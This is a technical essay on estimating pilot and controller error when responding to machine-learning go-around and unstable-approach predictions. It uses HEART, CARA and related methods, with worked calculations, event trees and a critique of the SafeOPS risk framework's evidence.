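Bell and Holroyd give 0.003 for type F. The figures for E and H are taken from those usually reproduced in later accounts of HEART, so anyone writing a real safety case should check them against Williams's papers. The arithmetic in secondary accounts needs checking too. In Bell and Holroyd's worked example, three conditions together multiply the starting value by about 37. That would raise their upper bound for type F from 0.009 to 0.33, but they give 0.58.

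None of the types quite describes a pilot deciding whether to believe a forecast. Type E doesn't cover the judgement involved, and type F requires a procedure, which the airline may not have written. Type D is a fairly routine task done rapidly or with scant attention. It fits a crew busy with the flaps at least as well as type E, and it has a higher starting value.

### Conditions that raise the probability

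HEART originally had 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. Shortage of time has a maximum of 11, so at worst it makes an error 11 times as likely. The conditions below seem the most relevant to a warning during the approach.

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situation | 17 | The crew has rarely or never had the warning before |
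| Shortage of time | 11 | The aircraft is about half a minute from the gate |
| Having to apply the opposite of a learned technique | 6 | Pilots who learned to act on measured values must act on a forecast |
| Poor or ambiguous feedback | 4 | The message is a general "unstable", with no mention of speed or descent rate |
| Misjudged risk | 4 | Every earlier unstable approach ended in a normal landing |
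| Distraction or interruption | 4 | The warning appears during the final flap setting |
| Inexperience | 3 | One of the pilots is new to the aircraft |
| Inconsistent displays or procedures | 3 | The same red marks both a predicted and an actual event |
| Time of day | 2.4 | The flight arrives at about three in the morning |

The values for unfamiliarity, time shortage, distraction, inconsistency and time of day come from *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016). Those for the opposite technique, misjudged risk and inexperience come from Bell and Holroyd's example. The value of 4 for poor feedback is the one usually quoted, and it needs the same check as the starting values for types E and H.

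Few conditions apply at full strength, so the analyst scales each multiplier by its assessed proportion of affect, from 0 for a condition that is absent to 1 for one that applies completely. If M is the maximum multiplier and P the proportion, the calculation is:

Error probability = starting value × [(M₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

Each pair of square brackets holds the factor for one condition. When P is 0, the factor is 1 and the condition has no effect, and when P is 1, the factor equals the full multiplier. For shortage of time, a proportion of 0.2 gives (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, so the error becomes three times as likely.

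When several conditions apply, the calculated probability can exceed 1, which is impossible. For example, starting from 0.02, shortage of time, poor feedback and misjudged risk at full strength give 0.02 × 11 × 4 × 4 = 3.52. Under HEART, the analyst records this as 1. SPAR-H, an American nuclear method based partly on HEART, uses a correction instead. The analyst subtracts 1 from the combined multiplier, multiplies by the starting value, adds 1, and divides the original result by this total. Here the combined multiplier is 176, so the divisor is 0.02 × 175 + 1 = 4.5 and the probability is 3.52 / 4.5 = 0.78. With either method, a result this high usually means that the analyst has chosen the wrong task type or counted the same difficulty more than once.

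### A crew that fails to act on a correct warning

Suppose the error is that a crew receives a correct warning but does not act on it before the gate. The numbers that follow are illustrative, because there appears to be no published measurement of this error for either of the two European assistants.

The analyst treats the response as type E, with a starting value of 0.02. Half a minute is enough for a prompt correction but leaves little time to discuss it, so shortage of time gets a proportion of 0.2. The display gives only a general message, and the pilots have to work out which value is the problem, so poor feedback gets 0.3.

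- Shortage of time: (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3
- Poor feedback: (4 − 1) × 0.3 + 1 = 1.9
- Error probability: 0.02 × 3 × 1.9 = 0.114

On these assumptions, the crew would fail to act on about one correct warning in nine.

Judging by the factors, shortage of time appears to be the bigger problem, since it triples the starting value while poor feedback nearly doubles it. Suppose the designers give the warning earlier, which halves the proportion for time to 0.1, and name the value that needs correcting, which cuts the proportion for feedback to 0.1. The factors then fall to 2 and 1.3, and the result to 0.02 × 2 × 1.3 = 0.052, or about one correct warning in nineteen.

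When calculated separately, the two remedies differ less in effect than the ranking suggests. The earlier warning alone lowers the probability of error to 0.076, and the clearer message alone lowers it to 0.078. The choice therefore depends on how much of each condition a remedy can remove and what drawbacks it has. An earlier warning relies on a less reliable prediction. A clearer message has to name the right value, which is difficult when the model's most influential input is the air pressure at the destination.

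The two remedies together reduce the probability by 54%, whatever the starting value. With type F, for example, the estimate would fall from 0.017 to 0.0078. HEART is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a display than for estimating the error rate itself. The comparison still depends on the proportions, which are the most subjective part of the method.

### How another analyst could get a different answer

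Bell and Holroyd warn that two assessors can calculate very different probabilities for the same task. They blame unclear descriptions of the task types and conditions, and the subjective choice of proportions. The crew example shows how large the differences can be:

| Choices | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 0.02 × 3 × 1.9 | 0.114 |
| Type F in place of type E | 0.003 × 3 × 1.9 | 0.017 |
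| Both proportions set at 0.5 | 0.02 × 6 × 2.5 | 0.30 |
| Misjudged risk added, with a proportion of 0.4 | 0.02 × 3 × 1.9 × 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Distraction added, with a proportion of 0.2 | 0.02 × 3 × 1.9 × 1.6 | 0.18 |
| Both proportions at 0.5, and misjudged risk at 0.4 | 0.02 × 6 × 2.5 × 2.2 | 0.66 |

The highest result is almost forty times the lowest, and an analyst could defend any of them. An airline with a written procedure for the warning could argue for type F. Someone who has watched a crew set the final flap on a gusty day might rate the shortage of time at 0.5. It would be odd to leave out misjudged risk, because nearly every unstable approach ends in an ordinary landing.

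Distraction is harder to justify because it overlaps with shortage of time. A crew occupied with the flaps is distracted and has less time to respond, so including both conditions may count one difficulty twice. Bell and Holroyd point to a similar overlap between the conditions and the task types. Type E already describes a rapid task, so its error probability of 0.02 may include some of the effect of time pressure.

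Analysts also have little guidance on how finely to divide a task before applying the method. The crew's response to a warning takes four steps, from noticing it to acting. An analyst who treats them as one task starts from an error probability of 0.02. Another analyst, who assigns 0.02 to each step and assumes that a mistake in any of them makes the response fail, starts from 1 − 0.98⁴, or 0.078. Dividing the task makes the estimate nearly four times as high before either analyst considers any conditions.

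Bell and Holroyd note that HEART cannot model dependence, the extent to which one error makes another more likely. If each of two pilots had a 0.114 chance of missing the warning and their errors were independent, both would miss it 1.3% of the time. If whatever distracted one pilot always distracted the other, both would miss it 11.4% of the time. The figure for pilots working through the same flap setting is probably somewhere in between. To estimate it, the analyst has to take a method from elsewhere, such as SPAR-H, which has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete.

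An assessment is more useful if two analysts make it separately and publish their reasons for each choice along with the range of results. If both prefer the same design across the whole range, their disagreement about the error rate matters much less.

### Why a prediction does not qualify for the lowest value

Type H starts at one error in 50,000 attempts, a thousand times lower than type E. With the two conditions from the illustration, the probability would be 0.000114, or one failure in about 8,800 correct warnings. A manufacturer might favor type H because the assistant is automated, supervises the approach and prompts the crew to respond.

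But the description requires the automation to interpret the system's state accurately. When it does, and the operator knows that it does, the operator has little to do except carry out the command, so a very low error rate is believable. The SafeClouds.eu model gives a false warning in 15% of cases, and it predicts a state that the aircraft has not yet reached, so the crew has to decide whether to believe it. An analyst who chose type H would assume that this decision almost never goes wrong, although it is the main thing the assessment is meant to examine.

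Adding a condition for unreliable equipment does not solve the problem. Gibson and Kirwan, in *Application of the CARA HRA Tool to Air Traffic Management Safety Cases*, set the maximum multiplier for unreliable instrumentation at 1.6. Applying it in full would raise 0.00002 only to 0.000032, or one error in about 31,000 attempts. The multiplier accounts for harder conditions, but the result would still be an estimate for obeying a command rather than weighing up a forecast.

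A landing monitor that announces excessive speed comes closer to type H, because it compares a measured value with a fixed limit. But an error probability of 0.00002 would be hard to defend for the crew's decision to go around, because crews rarely abandon an unstable approach.

### CARA, the version for controllers

Incident reports had given researchers a good understanding of the kinds of mistakes controllers make, but almost no figures for how often they make them. Kirwan and Gibson (2007), in *CARA*, attributed this partly to how well controllers recover from errors, since a mistake that someone corrects a few seconds later may leave no record. They also doubted that data from nuclear plants or railways would apply to air traffic control, where the work is very different.

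CARA keeps HEART's formula but replaces its tables. Gibson and Kirwan took the starting values from published experiments, simulations and, where necessary, expert judgement. They used a geometric mean, which averages numbers on a logarithmic scale, to combine results from studies of similar tasks. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 0.001 is 0.01, while the ordinary average is about 0.05 and mostly reflects the larger number. Where they had enough data, they also calculated 95% confidence intervals.

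Several of the resulting task types match steps in the tower controller's work with a go-around prediction:

| CARA task type | Error probability | 95% interval | Matching step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a visual change in the display | 0.13 | 0.05–0.3 | An arrival's label changes colour when the model predicts a go-around |
| Respond to a unique and trusted audible and visual indication | 0.0004 | None given | The prediction has its own sound and symbol, and the controller trusts it |
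| Identify an unanticipated change in the radar display | 0.3 | 0.2–0.5 | The model misses a go-around, and the controller has to notice it unaided |
| Solve a complex conflict under time pressure | 0.19 | 0.09–0.39 | A departure and an aircraft going around are climbing close together |
| Issue an instruction without a verbal slip | 0.002 | 0.001–0.003 | The controller tells the departing crew to hold |

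A controller is 325 times as likely to miss a change of colour as to miss a trusted alarm with its own sound. Differences like this can help designers. A trial of CARA on a display for airport controllers highlighted the value of a dedicated audible and visual alarm, which had been overlooked in the original safety case.

Adding a sound to a go-around prediction would not be enough to justify using 0.0004, because the controller also has to trust the prediction, and go-arounds are so rare that most of the warnings would probably be false. The first row of the table is the safer choice. If traffic complexity, which has a maximum multiplier of 10, applied at a proportion of 0.1, the illustrative result would be 0.13 × 1.9 = 0.25. The same calculation for the ends of the interval gives a range of 0.10 to 0.57.

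CARA's "trust in system" condition is the one an analyst would most want to use for a fallible prediction, but Gibson and Kirwan give it no multiplier. The analyst has to leave trust out or invent a number. Weather, the quality of communications and degraded equipment have no multipliers either.

CARA deals with some of the double counting in HEART. Under its description of the time-pressured conflict, analysts do not add the condition for time pressure, because the 0.19 already includes it. CARA's multipliers, though, are mostly a synthesis of those in older methods. Having to unlearn a technique has a maximum multiplier of 24 in CARA, compared with 6 in HEART, but this difference is not evidence that controllers find unlearning four times as hard as other people do. Four of the starting values, including those for spotting and solving routine conflicts, are "holding values" for use until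 better data are available.

Gibson and Kirwan tried CARA on three existing safety cases and made 27 assessments. One case covered an aircraft landing guidance system, which an earlier team had assessed with HEART, assigning every task to one of two task types. CARA offered six, which made the choice easier and reduced the number of conditions the analysts had to add. The two sets of results were generally within a factor of ten of each other. This is mildly encouraging, but methods that share a formula tend to agree, and nobody knew the true error rates. Pilots performed some of the tasks in this case, such as selecting the type of approach, but Gibson and Kirwan left developing task types for pilots to future work.

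### How close the estimates come to real error rates

The main test of HEART took place in 1997. As Bell and Holroyd describe it, Barry Kirwan and colleagues gave 30 practitioners the same 30 tasks, whose true error probabilities only the researchers knew. Ten people used HEART, ten used THERP (the method in the 1983 nuclear handbook), and ten used a quicker screening method called JHEDI. The estimates correlated significantly with the true values for all three methods, and none clearly did best. Two other validation studies had similar results.

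*Estimating the impact of label design*, which applies HEART to medication errors, reports more of the figures. There were 23 significant individual correlations, presumably for 23 of the 30 practitioners. Precision in such studies normally means the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, not the share of warnings that prove correct. It ranged from 60% to 87% and averaged 72% across the three methods. The highest figure for HEART was 76.67%, or 23 of the 30 tasks.

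This standard is generous, since an estimate of 0.114 would meet it if the true probability were anywhere from 0.0114 to 1. Even so, on average more than a quarter of the estimates missed it. A practitioner can probably use HEART to tell an error that occurs once in ten attempts from one that occurs once in several thousand, but the results are not evidence that 0.114 is closer to the truth than 0.05 or 0.2.

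The 1997 exercise also tested estimates only for tasks as they stood, not whether improving one condition reduces the error rate by as much as the formula predicts. Using HEART to compare designs depends on that prediction being accurate. It could be tested for the cockpit assistant by comparing failure rates for the general message and the message that names a value, to see whether the second rate is about a third lower, as in the illustration.

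These results partly counter GAMA's view that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of a crew error. Researchers have validated HEART, but only to within a factor of ten and on tasks other than responding to a machine-learning prediction. A certification authority could therefore accept this evidence and still agree with GAMA.

### Old data and the revised tables

Williams compiled the original values in the 1980s, before researchers had searchable databases, and critics have asked whether the values still hold. In response, Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers, abstracts and online sources. They accepted the 180 papers that had at least ten participants in each condition, participants representative of the working population, and usable data on errors.

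They concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions needed no change. They revised the other six upwards:

| Condition | Old multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent displays or procedures | 1.2 | 3 |
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 |
| Disrupted sleep, for every 24 hours lost | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| More team members than the task needs | 1.03 | 1.2 |
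| Age, for every ten years from 25 to 85 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

They also added distraction, with a maximum of 4, and time of day, with a maximum of 2.4. People are most reliable around 4 p.m. and least reliable around 3 a.m.

The new value for inconsistent displays is the change that matters most for a warning system. Under the old table, an analyst could dismiss the use of the same colour for predictions and actual events, because it would have made errors at most 20% more likely. Under the new one, it could make them up to three times as likely. The new value is based on only a few studies, one of which found 2.2 times as many errors with an inconsistent interface, and Bell and Williams would like to see more research.

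Bell and Williams left 32 conditions unchanged, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because they kept a condition either if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it. For example, they say nobody has systematically studied a conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, which a crew may face when deciding whether to continue an unstable approach. They also set each maximum by judging the worst case from a cluster of results rather than by taking a simple average. Williams invented HEART and his company paid for part of the review, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

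Bell and Williams excluded studies that measured only reaction time, because turning a delay into an error probability requires further assumptions. This was reasonable for a general table, but "too late" is one of the main errors in both the pilot and the controller tables. A warning that takes four seconds longer to understand may cause no error at six miles but make an error certain close to the gate. HEART can represent this only through the proportion for shortage of time, whereas a simulator can measure the delay directly.

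A similar review of the starting values found evidence broadly consistent with the original values. There was little evidence for very low and very high probabilities, which is another reason for caution with type H.

### Computer displays and deliberate decisions

The nuclear industry faced a related problem when screens replaced dials and switches. *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020), which the consultancy Frazer-Nash prepared for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that the methods in use predate computer interfaces and can perform poorly on them. It rates HEART more favorably than the other methods, describing it as the published method in regular use with the strongest focus on psychology and the attributes of the task.

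The report's main concern is the analyst's judgment. Research in 2012 found that analysts' ratings of working conditions differed from the actual conditions, and these mistakes significantly affected the final probabilities. The report concludes that no one seems able to hold a complex interface in mind and turn it into one starting value and a few well-judged adjustments. One proposed remedy is for analysts to start from how often a condition is present in comparable work, which would limit how far a single opinion could move the estimate.

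Another finding in the report is evidence against multiplying the factors. In HEART, a shortage of time multiplies the error probability by the same amount whether the operator is a novice or an expert. But when Liu and Li (2014) had students follow emergency procedures on a simulated plant, the effect of task complexity depended on how much time and experience the students had. The students also made more errors than SPAR-H had predicted, though we can infer little about error rates in a real control room from people who are not experienced operators. If conditions do interact in this way, multiplying separate factors could overestimate or underestimate a busy crew's error probability.

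Deliberate decisions are a more basic difficulty. Bell and Holroyd report that critics fault early methods such as HEART for neglecting context, organisational factors and errors that involve wrong actions rather than omissions. French et al. (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, go further and conclude that no method yet combines everything known about individuals, teams and organisations in an overall assessment of risk.

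The go-around rule provides a rough test of HEART. Crews continued 97% of the unstable approaches in the recordings that SafeTeam reviews. Going around at the gate is a procedure with some checking, so type F seems to fit. Even with shortage of time and misjudged risk at full strength, the calculation gives an error probability of only 0.003 × 11 × 4 = 0.13. An analyst could reach 0.88 by starting from type E, but would probably not have chosen it without already knowing the observed rate. Most of the crews had presumably decided that they could land safely, rather than failed at a task, and HEART has no starting value for a rule that people routinely set aside.

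The same weakness affects some rows of the pilot and controller tables more than others. HEART is reasonably suited to estimating how likely a pilot is to notice the warning late or misread it, but less suited to estimating how likely a pilot is to understand the warning and reject it because the speed is already falling. Bell and Holroyd mention the INTENT method for errors of intention, but found little evidence that anyone uses it. For rows that describe such errors, observed behaviour on similar approaches is a better starting point than a generic task type.

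### Human reliability and learned predictions

Newer methods give the analyst more ways to describe a decision. Jafarli and Al-Douri applied one such method, Phoenix, to the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Phoenix separates the crew's work into gathering information, deciding and acting, and lists 19 ways of failing across the three. Jafarli and Al-Douri also used a category that Levine had proposed adding to Phoenix, "no action taken", which distinguishes a crew that never responds from one that responds late. They then traced the failures back to conditions such as stress and poor training, using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of linked causes with a probability for each link.

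They found 13 failures of seven kinds. Nine were in the action phase, three in decisions and one in gathering information. For the task of holding the control column, high stress and reduced attention raised the probability of an incorrect operation from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

The analysis shows more of what leads to an error than a HEART calculation does, but it is weak evidence that the probabilities are right. Jafarli and Al-Douri consider it reasonable that the lowest probabilities belong to the steps the crew completed successfully. However, a single accident cannot confirm a probability, and analysts who know the outcome may describe the conditions to fit it. Jafarli and Al-Douri also present the case in the context of artificial intelligence, although the 737 MAX software followed fixed rules and was not trained on data. The pilots faced a system acting on a false measurement, whereas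 SADA's prediction can be wrong even when every measurement is correct.

Jafarli and Al-Douri say that future work should define how AI systems fail, estimate the probability of each failure and combine the results with human reliability methods. For a model that predicts unstable approaches, the first two tasks are comparatively easy, because flight recordings show how often it gives a false warning or misses an event. How often crews respond wrongly to each kind of output is much less certain. The HEART tables contain no data on people using learned predictions, so an analyst has to use values from other tasks until simulator trials provide better ones.

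## Combining human error with model error

An analyst may estimate that a tower controller would miss one correct go-around warning in four. That figure alone does not show how much the tool improves safety, because a controller can only act on warnings that the model gives, and some of those are wrong. To combine the two kinds of error, the analyst can draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with one approach and branches wherever the outcome could differ. For a go-around prediction, the tree has four branching points:

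1. The aircraft goes around or lands.
2. The model gives a warning or does not.
3. The controller accepts the warning and prepares for a go-around, or rejects or overlooks it.
4. If a conflict develops, somebody resolves it in time or nobody does.

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that outcome. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier events in the path. For example, controllers may accept correct warnings more readily than false ones, because an aircraft that is about to go around often looks fast or high on the radar.

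### The controller's tree for 100,000 approaches

*Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues) reports 646 go-arounds in 227,044 approaches to Munich airport, or about 285 per 100,000. *D3.2 Integrated risk framework* (Abate and Humm, 2022) gives the SafeOPS tool's design target as 90% precision and 20% recall. With those values, the model would correctly warn of 57 of the 285 go-arounds, miss 228 and give about 6 false warnings.

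The tree below models the controller's response with the illustrative CARA result of 0.25 for overlooking a change in the display. The figures come from different sources, so the tree shows the method and does not measure a system in service.

| Path | Number per 100,000 approaches | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Go-around, warning, controller prepares | 43 | Controller holds the departure or has a plan ready |
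| Go-around, warning, controller overlooks it | 14 | Controller reacts when the go-around begins, as today |
| Go-around, no warning | 228 | Controller reacts when the go-around begins, as today |
| Landing, warning | 6 | Unnecessary delay, or a conflict if the controller gives the runway to someone else |
| Landing, no warning | 99,709 | Normal landing |

The warning helps the controller prepare for 43 of the 285 go-arounds, or 15%. This share is the recall (0.2) multiplied by the probability that the controller acts on a correct warning (0.75). For this tool, the model's misses limit the benefit far more than the controller's errors do. A better display that halved the controller's error probability would raise the share to 17.5%, and a controller who never overlooked a warning would raise it to 20%. Doubling the recall would raise it to 30% with the same display.

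The last branching point requires assuming that one go-around in ten has a departure close ahead and that the controller fails to resolve the conflict with probability 0.19, CARA's value for a complex conflict under time pressure. Without the tool, 28.5 go-arounds would lead to a conflict, and 5.4 of those conflicts would remain unresolved. If preparing for a go-around always prevents the conflict, the tool would reduce the number of unresolved conflicts to 4.6. In an unresolved conflict, the aircraft come closer than the rules allow but do not necessarily collide.

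A controller can infer very little from the absence of a warning. One in 351 arrivals goes around, compared with one in 438 of those without a warning. A controller who assumed an aircraft would land because no warning appeared would be wrong almost as often as one who assumed it without the tool.

Unannounced go-arounds are much more common than useful warnings, so if the tool made controllers less ready for go-arounds it did not predict, the loss could cancel the gain. Assuming that being unprepared reduces safety as much as being prepared improves it, the tool would bring no net benefit if it left controllers unprepared for an additional 19% (43/228) of the unannounced go-arounds, even if every warning were correct.

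### Performance at different distances and airports

Go-arounds are rare, so a system that predicts them can easily give too many false warnings. SafeOPS keeps false warnings rare by warning the tower only when a go-around is very likely, but as a result it misses four out of five go-arounds. According to *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, controllers find these misses acceptable if the predictions they do receive carry 90% confidence.

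The Munich results come close to the design aim at four nautical miles from the runway. The table applies them to a rate of 285 go-arounds per 100,000 approaches. The warning times assume the researchers' simulated scenario, in which an aircraft flying at 135 knots goes around 0.9 miles from the runway.

| Distance at prediction | Precision | Recall | Correct warnings | False warnings | Missed go-arounds | Time before go-around |
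|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 90.9% | 7.8% | 22 | 2 | 263 | 136 seconds |
| 4 miles | 87.1% | 20.9% | 60 | 9 | 225 | 83 seconds |
| 2 miles | 88.0% | 34.1% | 97 | 13 | 188 | 29 seconds |

Predicting at two miles instead of six would give the controller more than four times as many correct warnings, but by then it may be too late to hold the departure. In the study's two-mile scenario, the departing aircraft already has its take-off clearance when the warning appears.

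The precision figures are given to more decimal places than the data justify. They are consistent with a test set of 129 go-arounds, a fifth of the total, in which the model gave 11 warnings at six miles, 31 at four and 50 at two. If 27 of the 31 warnings at four miles were correct, the true precision there could plausibly lie between 71% and 95%. Abate and Humm expected precision to rise as the aircraft came closer, but there are too few warnings to confirm or refute that.

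Precision would also change from airport to airport. Figuet et al. (2023) describe a public data set of more than 9 million landings and over 33,000 go-arounds, a rate of about 365 per 100,000. At that rate, precision would be 92% if the SafeOPS design kept its recall and its rate of false warnings. At an airport with only 100 go-arounds per 100,000 approaches, it would fall to 76%, and controllers who had learned to treat a warning as nearly certain would be wrong about one time in four. Hansen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Go-Around Prediction Modelling*, trained their method on data from New York JFK and San Francisco and report that it performs well at each. This does not show that a model trained at one airport would work at another.

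Rare warnings make it hard for controllers to learn how far to trust the tool. A controller who handled 20,000 arrivals a year would see about 13 warnings, one or two of them false. The controller could need several years to tell whether the tool's precision was 90% or 75%.

### What a pilot would see at a realistic base rate

An early model for pilots shows how misleading a published precision can be. Wang used 28 days of tracking data from one runway at Newark, covering 8,158 approaches, to estimate at ten, six and three miles whether an approach would be stable. SafeTeam reports that the model had a precision of 76.0% and a recall of 63.9% at six miles. But 47.6% of the approaches counted as unstable because they did not meet Wang's criteria for stability from 1,000 feet down to the runway.

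In 10,000 such approaches, 4,760 would be unstable, and the model would correctly warn of 3,042 of them. At a precision of 76%, it would also give 960 false warnings for the 5,240 stable approaches, a false-positive rate of 18%. SafeTeam cites a Flight Safety Foundation figure of 3–5% for unstable approaches. If 4% were unstable, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the model would give 256 correct warnings and about 1,760 false ones. Precision would drop to 13%, with roughly seven false warnings for every correct one.

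The same calculation puts later models on a common footing:

| Model | Unstable approaches in the data | Published precision | Recall | Precision at a 4% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, at 6 miles | 47.6% | 76% | 64% | 13% |
| Wang, at 3 miles | 47.6% | 87% | 76% | 23% |
| Neural network for light aircraft | 54% | 79% | 91% | 12% |
| SafeClouds.eu decision-tree model, at 4 miles | About 5% | 85% | 53% | 82% |
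| SafeClouds.eu neural network | About 17%, inferred from its results | 77% | 98% | 40% |

Wang's best result is for predictions made three miles out, which is too late to be of much use because the aircraft is already at the 1,000-foot gate. The light-aircraft figures come from a different kind of flying, with its own altitude window and limits. They are in the table only as another example of a data set in which unstable approaches are unusually common.

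The comparison is not entirely fair to Wang. SafeTeam suspects that the stability criteria were at fault. If they were very strict, many of the "unstable" approaches were only slightly outside normal limits. The worst 4% would probably be easier to recognise, which would change recall and the false-positive rate. SafeTeam also found inconsistencies between two publications on the model and judged the results too inconclusive for its own project, so they are mainly of historical interest.

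The SafeClouds.eu researchers had the opposite problem, too few unstable approaches to learn from. They used SMOTE, a technique that generates synthetic cases resembling the rare ones. This can help a model learn, but synthetic cases left in the test data would raise the base rate and therefore the precision. That might explain why the neural network's results imply that 17% of approaches were unstable, although SafeTeam does not give this reason.

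For the twelve models tested on 79,766 approaches, SafeTeam reports a different measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all warning thresholds. The best model scored 0.608 when predicting 20 seconds before the gate. Random guessing would score about 0.04 on those data, so the model clearly did much better than chance, but the number of false warnings a crew would get at a chosen threshold cannot be calculated from this score. The SafeClouds.eu decision-tree model scored 0.77 on its own data. There appear to be no published precision and recall figures for the model SafeTeam developed later, so the SafeClouds.eu results remain the best available basis for a calculation.

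At a base rate of 5%, 500 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and the decision-tree model would miss 235 of them. If the crew had an 11.4% chance of failing to act on a correct warning, as in the illustrative HEART calculation, another 30 would go uncorrected. The earlier and clearer warning described with that calculation would cut the 30 to about 14. This is a useful reduction, but the model's misses would still account for most of the approaches that stayed unstable.

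The crew's error probability also depends on the model. With Wang's 13% precision, crews would learn within weeks that most warnings were false, and 11.4% would no longer be a believable estimate of the probability that they ignore a correct one. An analyst therefore needs a new estimate for each model and threshold, ideally from pilots who have experienced the resulting rate of false warnings.

### Barriers and gates in the SafeOPS risk framework

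Abate and Humm worked backwards from accidents to the failures that could lead to them, whereas an event tree follows one prediction forwards. They used Eurocontrol's Accident-Incident Model (AIM), a set of templates for different types of accident. Each template places normal operations at the bottom and the accident at the top, with safety barriers in between. Each time a barrier fails, the situation moves up to a more dangerous stage, called a precursor, until another barrier stops it.

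Each barrier has a fault tree below it, which breaks the barrier's failure into smaller failures, such as missing radar data or a controller's misuse of good data. The analyst connects these with gates. At an AND gate, the larger failure occurs only if all the smaller ones do. For example, a wrong clearance puts an aircraft on an occupied runway only if the controller issues it and the crew carries it out without noticing. If those failures had probabilities of 0.001 and 0.1 and were independent, the probability of both would be 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

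At an OR gate, any one of the smaller failures is enough to cause the larger one. If the radar data were missing with a probability of 0.001 and the controller misused them with a probability of 0.002, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − (0.999 × 0.998), or just under 0.003.

AIM assumes that separate failures at the same level are independent. This makes little difference at an OR gate when the probabilities are small, but at an AND gate it can make the calculated probability of failure far too low, for example when two pilots miss the same warning. A prediction could also make the controller's and the crew's failures dependent. One of the controllers who reviewed the framework wondered whether telling a crew early what to do "in case of" a go-around might influence its decision to go around. If it did, the crew would no longer be an independent check, and the prediction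 could help cause the go-around it predicted.

SafeOPS treats the go-around as a barrier, not an incident, because it prevents something worse. During a go-around, the controller has four functions: managing the runway, keeping aircraft separated, protecting lighter aircraft from the turbulent wake of heavier ones, and directing aircraft clear of terrain. Abate and Humm marked the elements in each template that a prediction would change. They also added a model for a departing aircraft that runs off the runway after the controller cancels its take-off, because AIM had no template for it.

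| Function or risk | What the prediction changes | Controllers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Runway management | Adds a misleading prediction as a source of bad information, and a wrong assessment that results from it | Slightly better awareness of the traffic, with misleading effects very unlikely |
| Separation | Affects the picture of the traffic, the time to detect and act, and the instructions to pilots | More awareness, and no harm from false or missing warnings |
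| Wake turbulence | Gives more time to check aircraft types and plan | Minor to moderate support |
| Terrain | Reduces time pressure when giving instructions | Minor benefit or none |
| Cancelled take-off | Could prompt the controller to stop a departure that is already rolling | Possible in theory but very unlikely |

The wake example best shows the benefit of a reliable go-around warning, which would let the controller hold a departure only when a go-around was likely. If controllers planned for every arrival to go around, they would need very large gaps whenever a heavy aircraft departed ahead of a lighter one, causing unacceptable delays. They instead accept smaller gaps and plan to order an immediate turn if the arrival goes around. If the go-around happens within two miles of the runway, the crew may have to turn steeply or climb fast.

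Abate and Humm also describe how an airport's safety team could quantify the framework, using a procedure based on HEART to compare the barriers with and without the tool. SafeOPS proposed this but did not carry it out. Some of the AIM templates, including the one for runway collisions, did not yet have failure rates.

A team doing the calculation would have to apply the benefit only to the go-arounds that the tool predicts. Suppose an early warning halves the factor for shortage of time from 6 to 3. If the controller receives and acts on a warning for 15% of go-arounds, the average factor is 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 6 = 5.55. Time pressure then contributes 7.5% less to the error rate. The reduction would be 50% only if the controller received and acted on a warning for every go-around.

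### How strong is the evidence that harm is unlikely?

Abate and Humm conclude that the tool's possible harms are "highly unlikely" and smaller than its benefits. Their main concern is that a controller might treat the prediction as certain, for example by letting another aircraft cross the runway because the arrival is "going around" anyway. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded SafeOPS, also lists false predictions and overconfidence among the risks. Abate and Beller (2023) later repeated the favourable conclusion.

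That verdict rests partly on training that teaches controllers never to base a clearance on an assumption or clear aircraft into a potential conflict. Controllers also always keep a second plan ready. To cause harm, a controller would have to mistake a probability for a fact and also ignore a safer option, a combination Abate and Humm regard as almost impossible. But the two mistakes are not independent, because a controller who is sure that the aircraft will go around has no reason to look for a safer option. Multiplying the two probabilities in Abate and Humm's fault trees would therefore understate the risk.

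The evidence consists of expert opinion from a small group. Abate and Humm presented their analysis to controllers in two workshops in 2022, with four participants according to the main text and five according to the appendix. Two more controllers then filled in questionnaires. They rated how much the prediction would mislead them in managing the runway on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (significantly), and answered 1 and 2. None of the controllers used the tool, which was not mature enough for them to test.

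Working controllers can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and Abate and Humm were right to ask them. But controllers are less able to predict their own complacency, which develops gradually and without their noticing. Airline pilots know that they must go around from an unstable approach, yet almost none do. Knowing a safety rule is therefore weak evidence of how people will behave under operational pressure, although the pilots' behaviour does not show that controllers would break their own rules.

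The questionnaires were also less favourable than the conclusion suggests. The main text reports that both controllers expected a moderate gain in time for keeping aircraft separated, but in the appendix one of them marked a minor reduction in available time for that and every other function. Abate and Humm acknowledge this concern elsewhere but consider it inconsistent with the other controller's views and with this controller's low scores for distraction. Since extra time is one of the tool's two main benefits, disagreement from one of only two respondents deserves more weight.

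The other respondent, a controller, said the list of effects was incomplete for three of the five risks. With a prediction on the screen, the controller might more often turn a departing aircraft off its planned route or stop its climb. Pilots, especially private pilots, may misunderstand such instructions, and without the tool the controller would give them only when necessary. The controller also pointed out that a false warning wastes time and capacity. These effects are milder than a conflict on the runway but far more likely, and a tree with only the dramatic errors would omit them.

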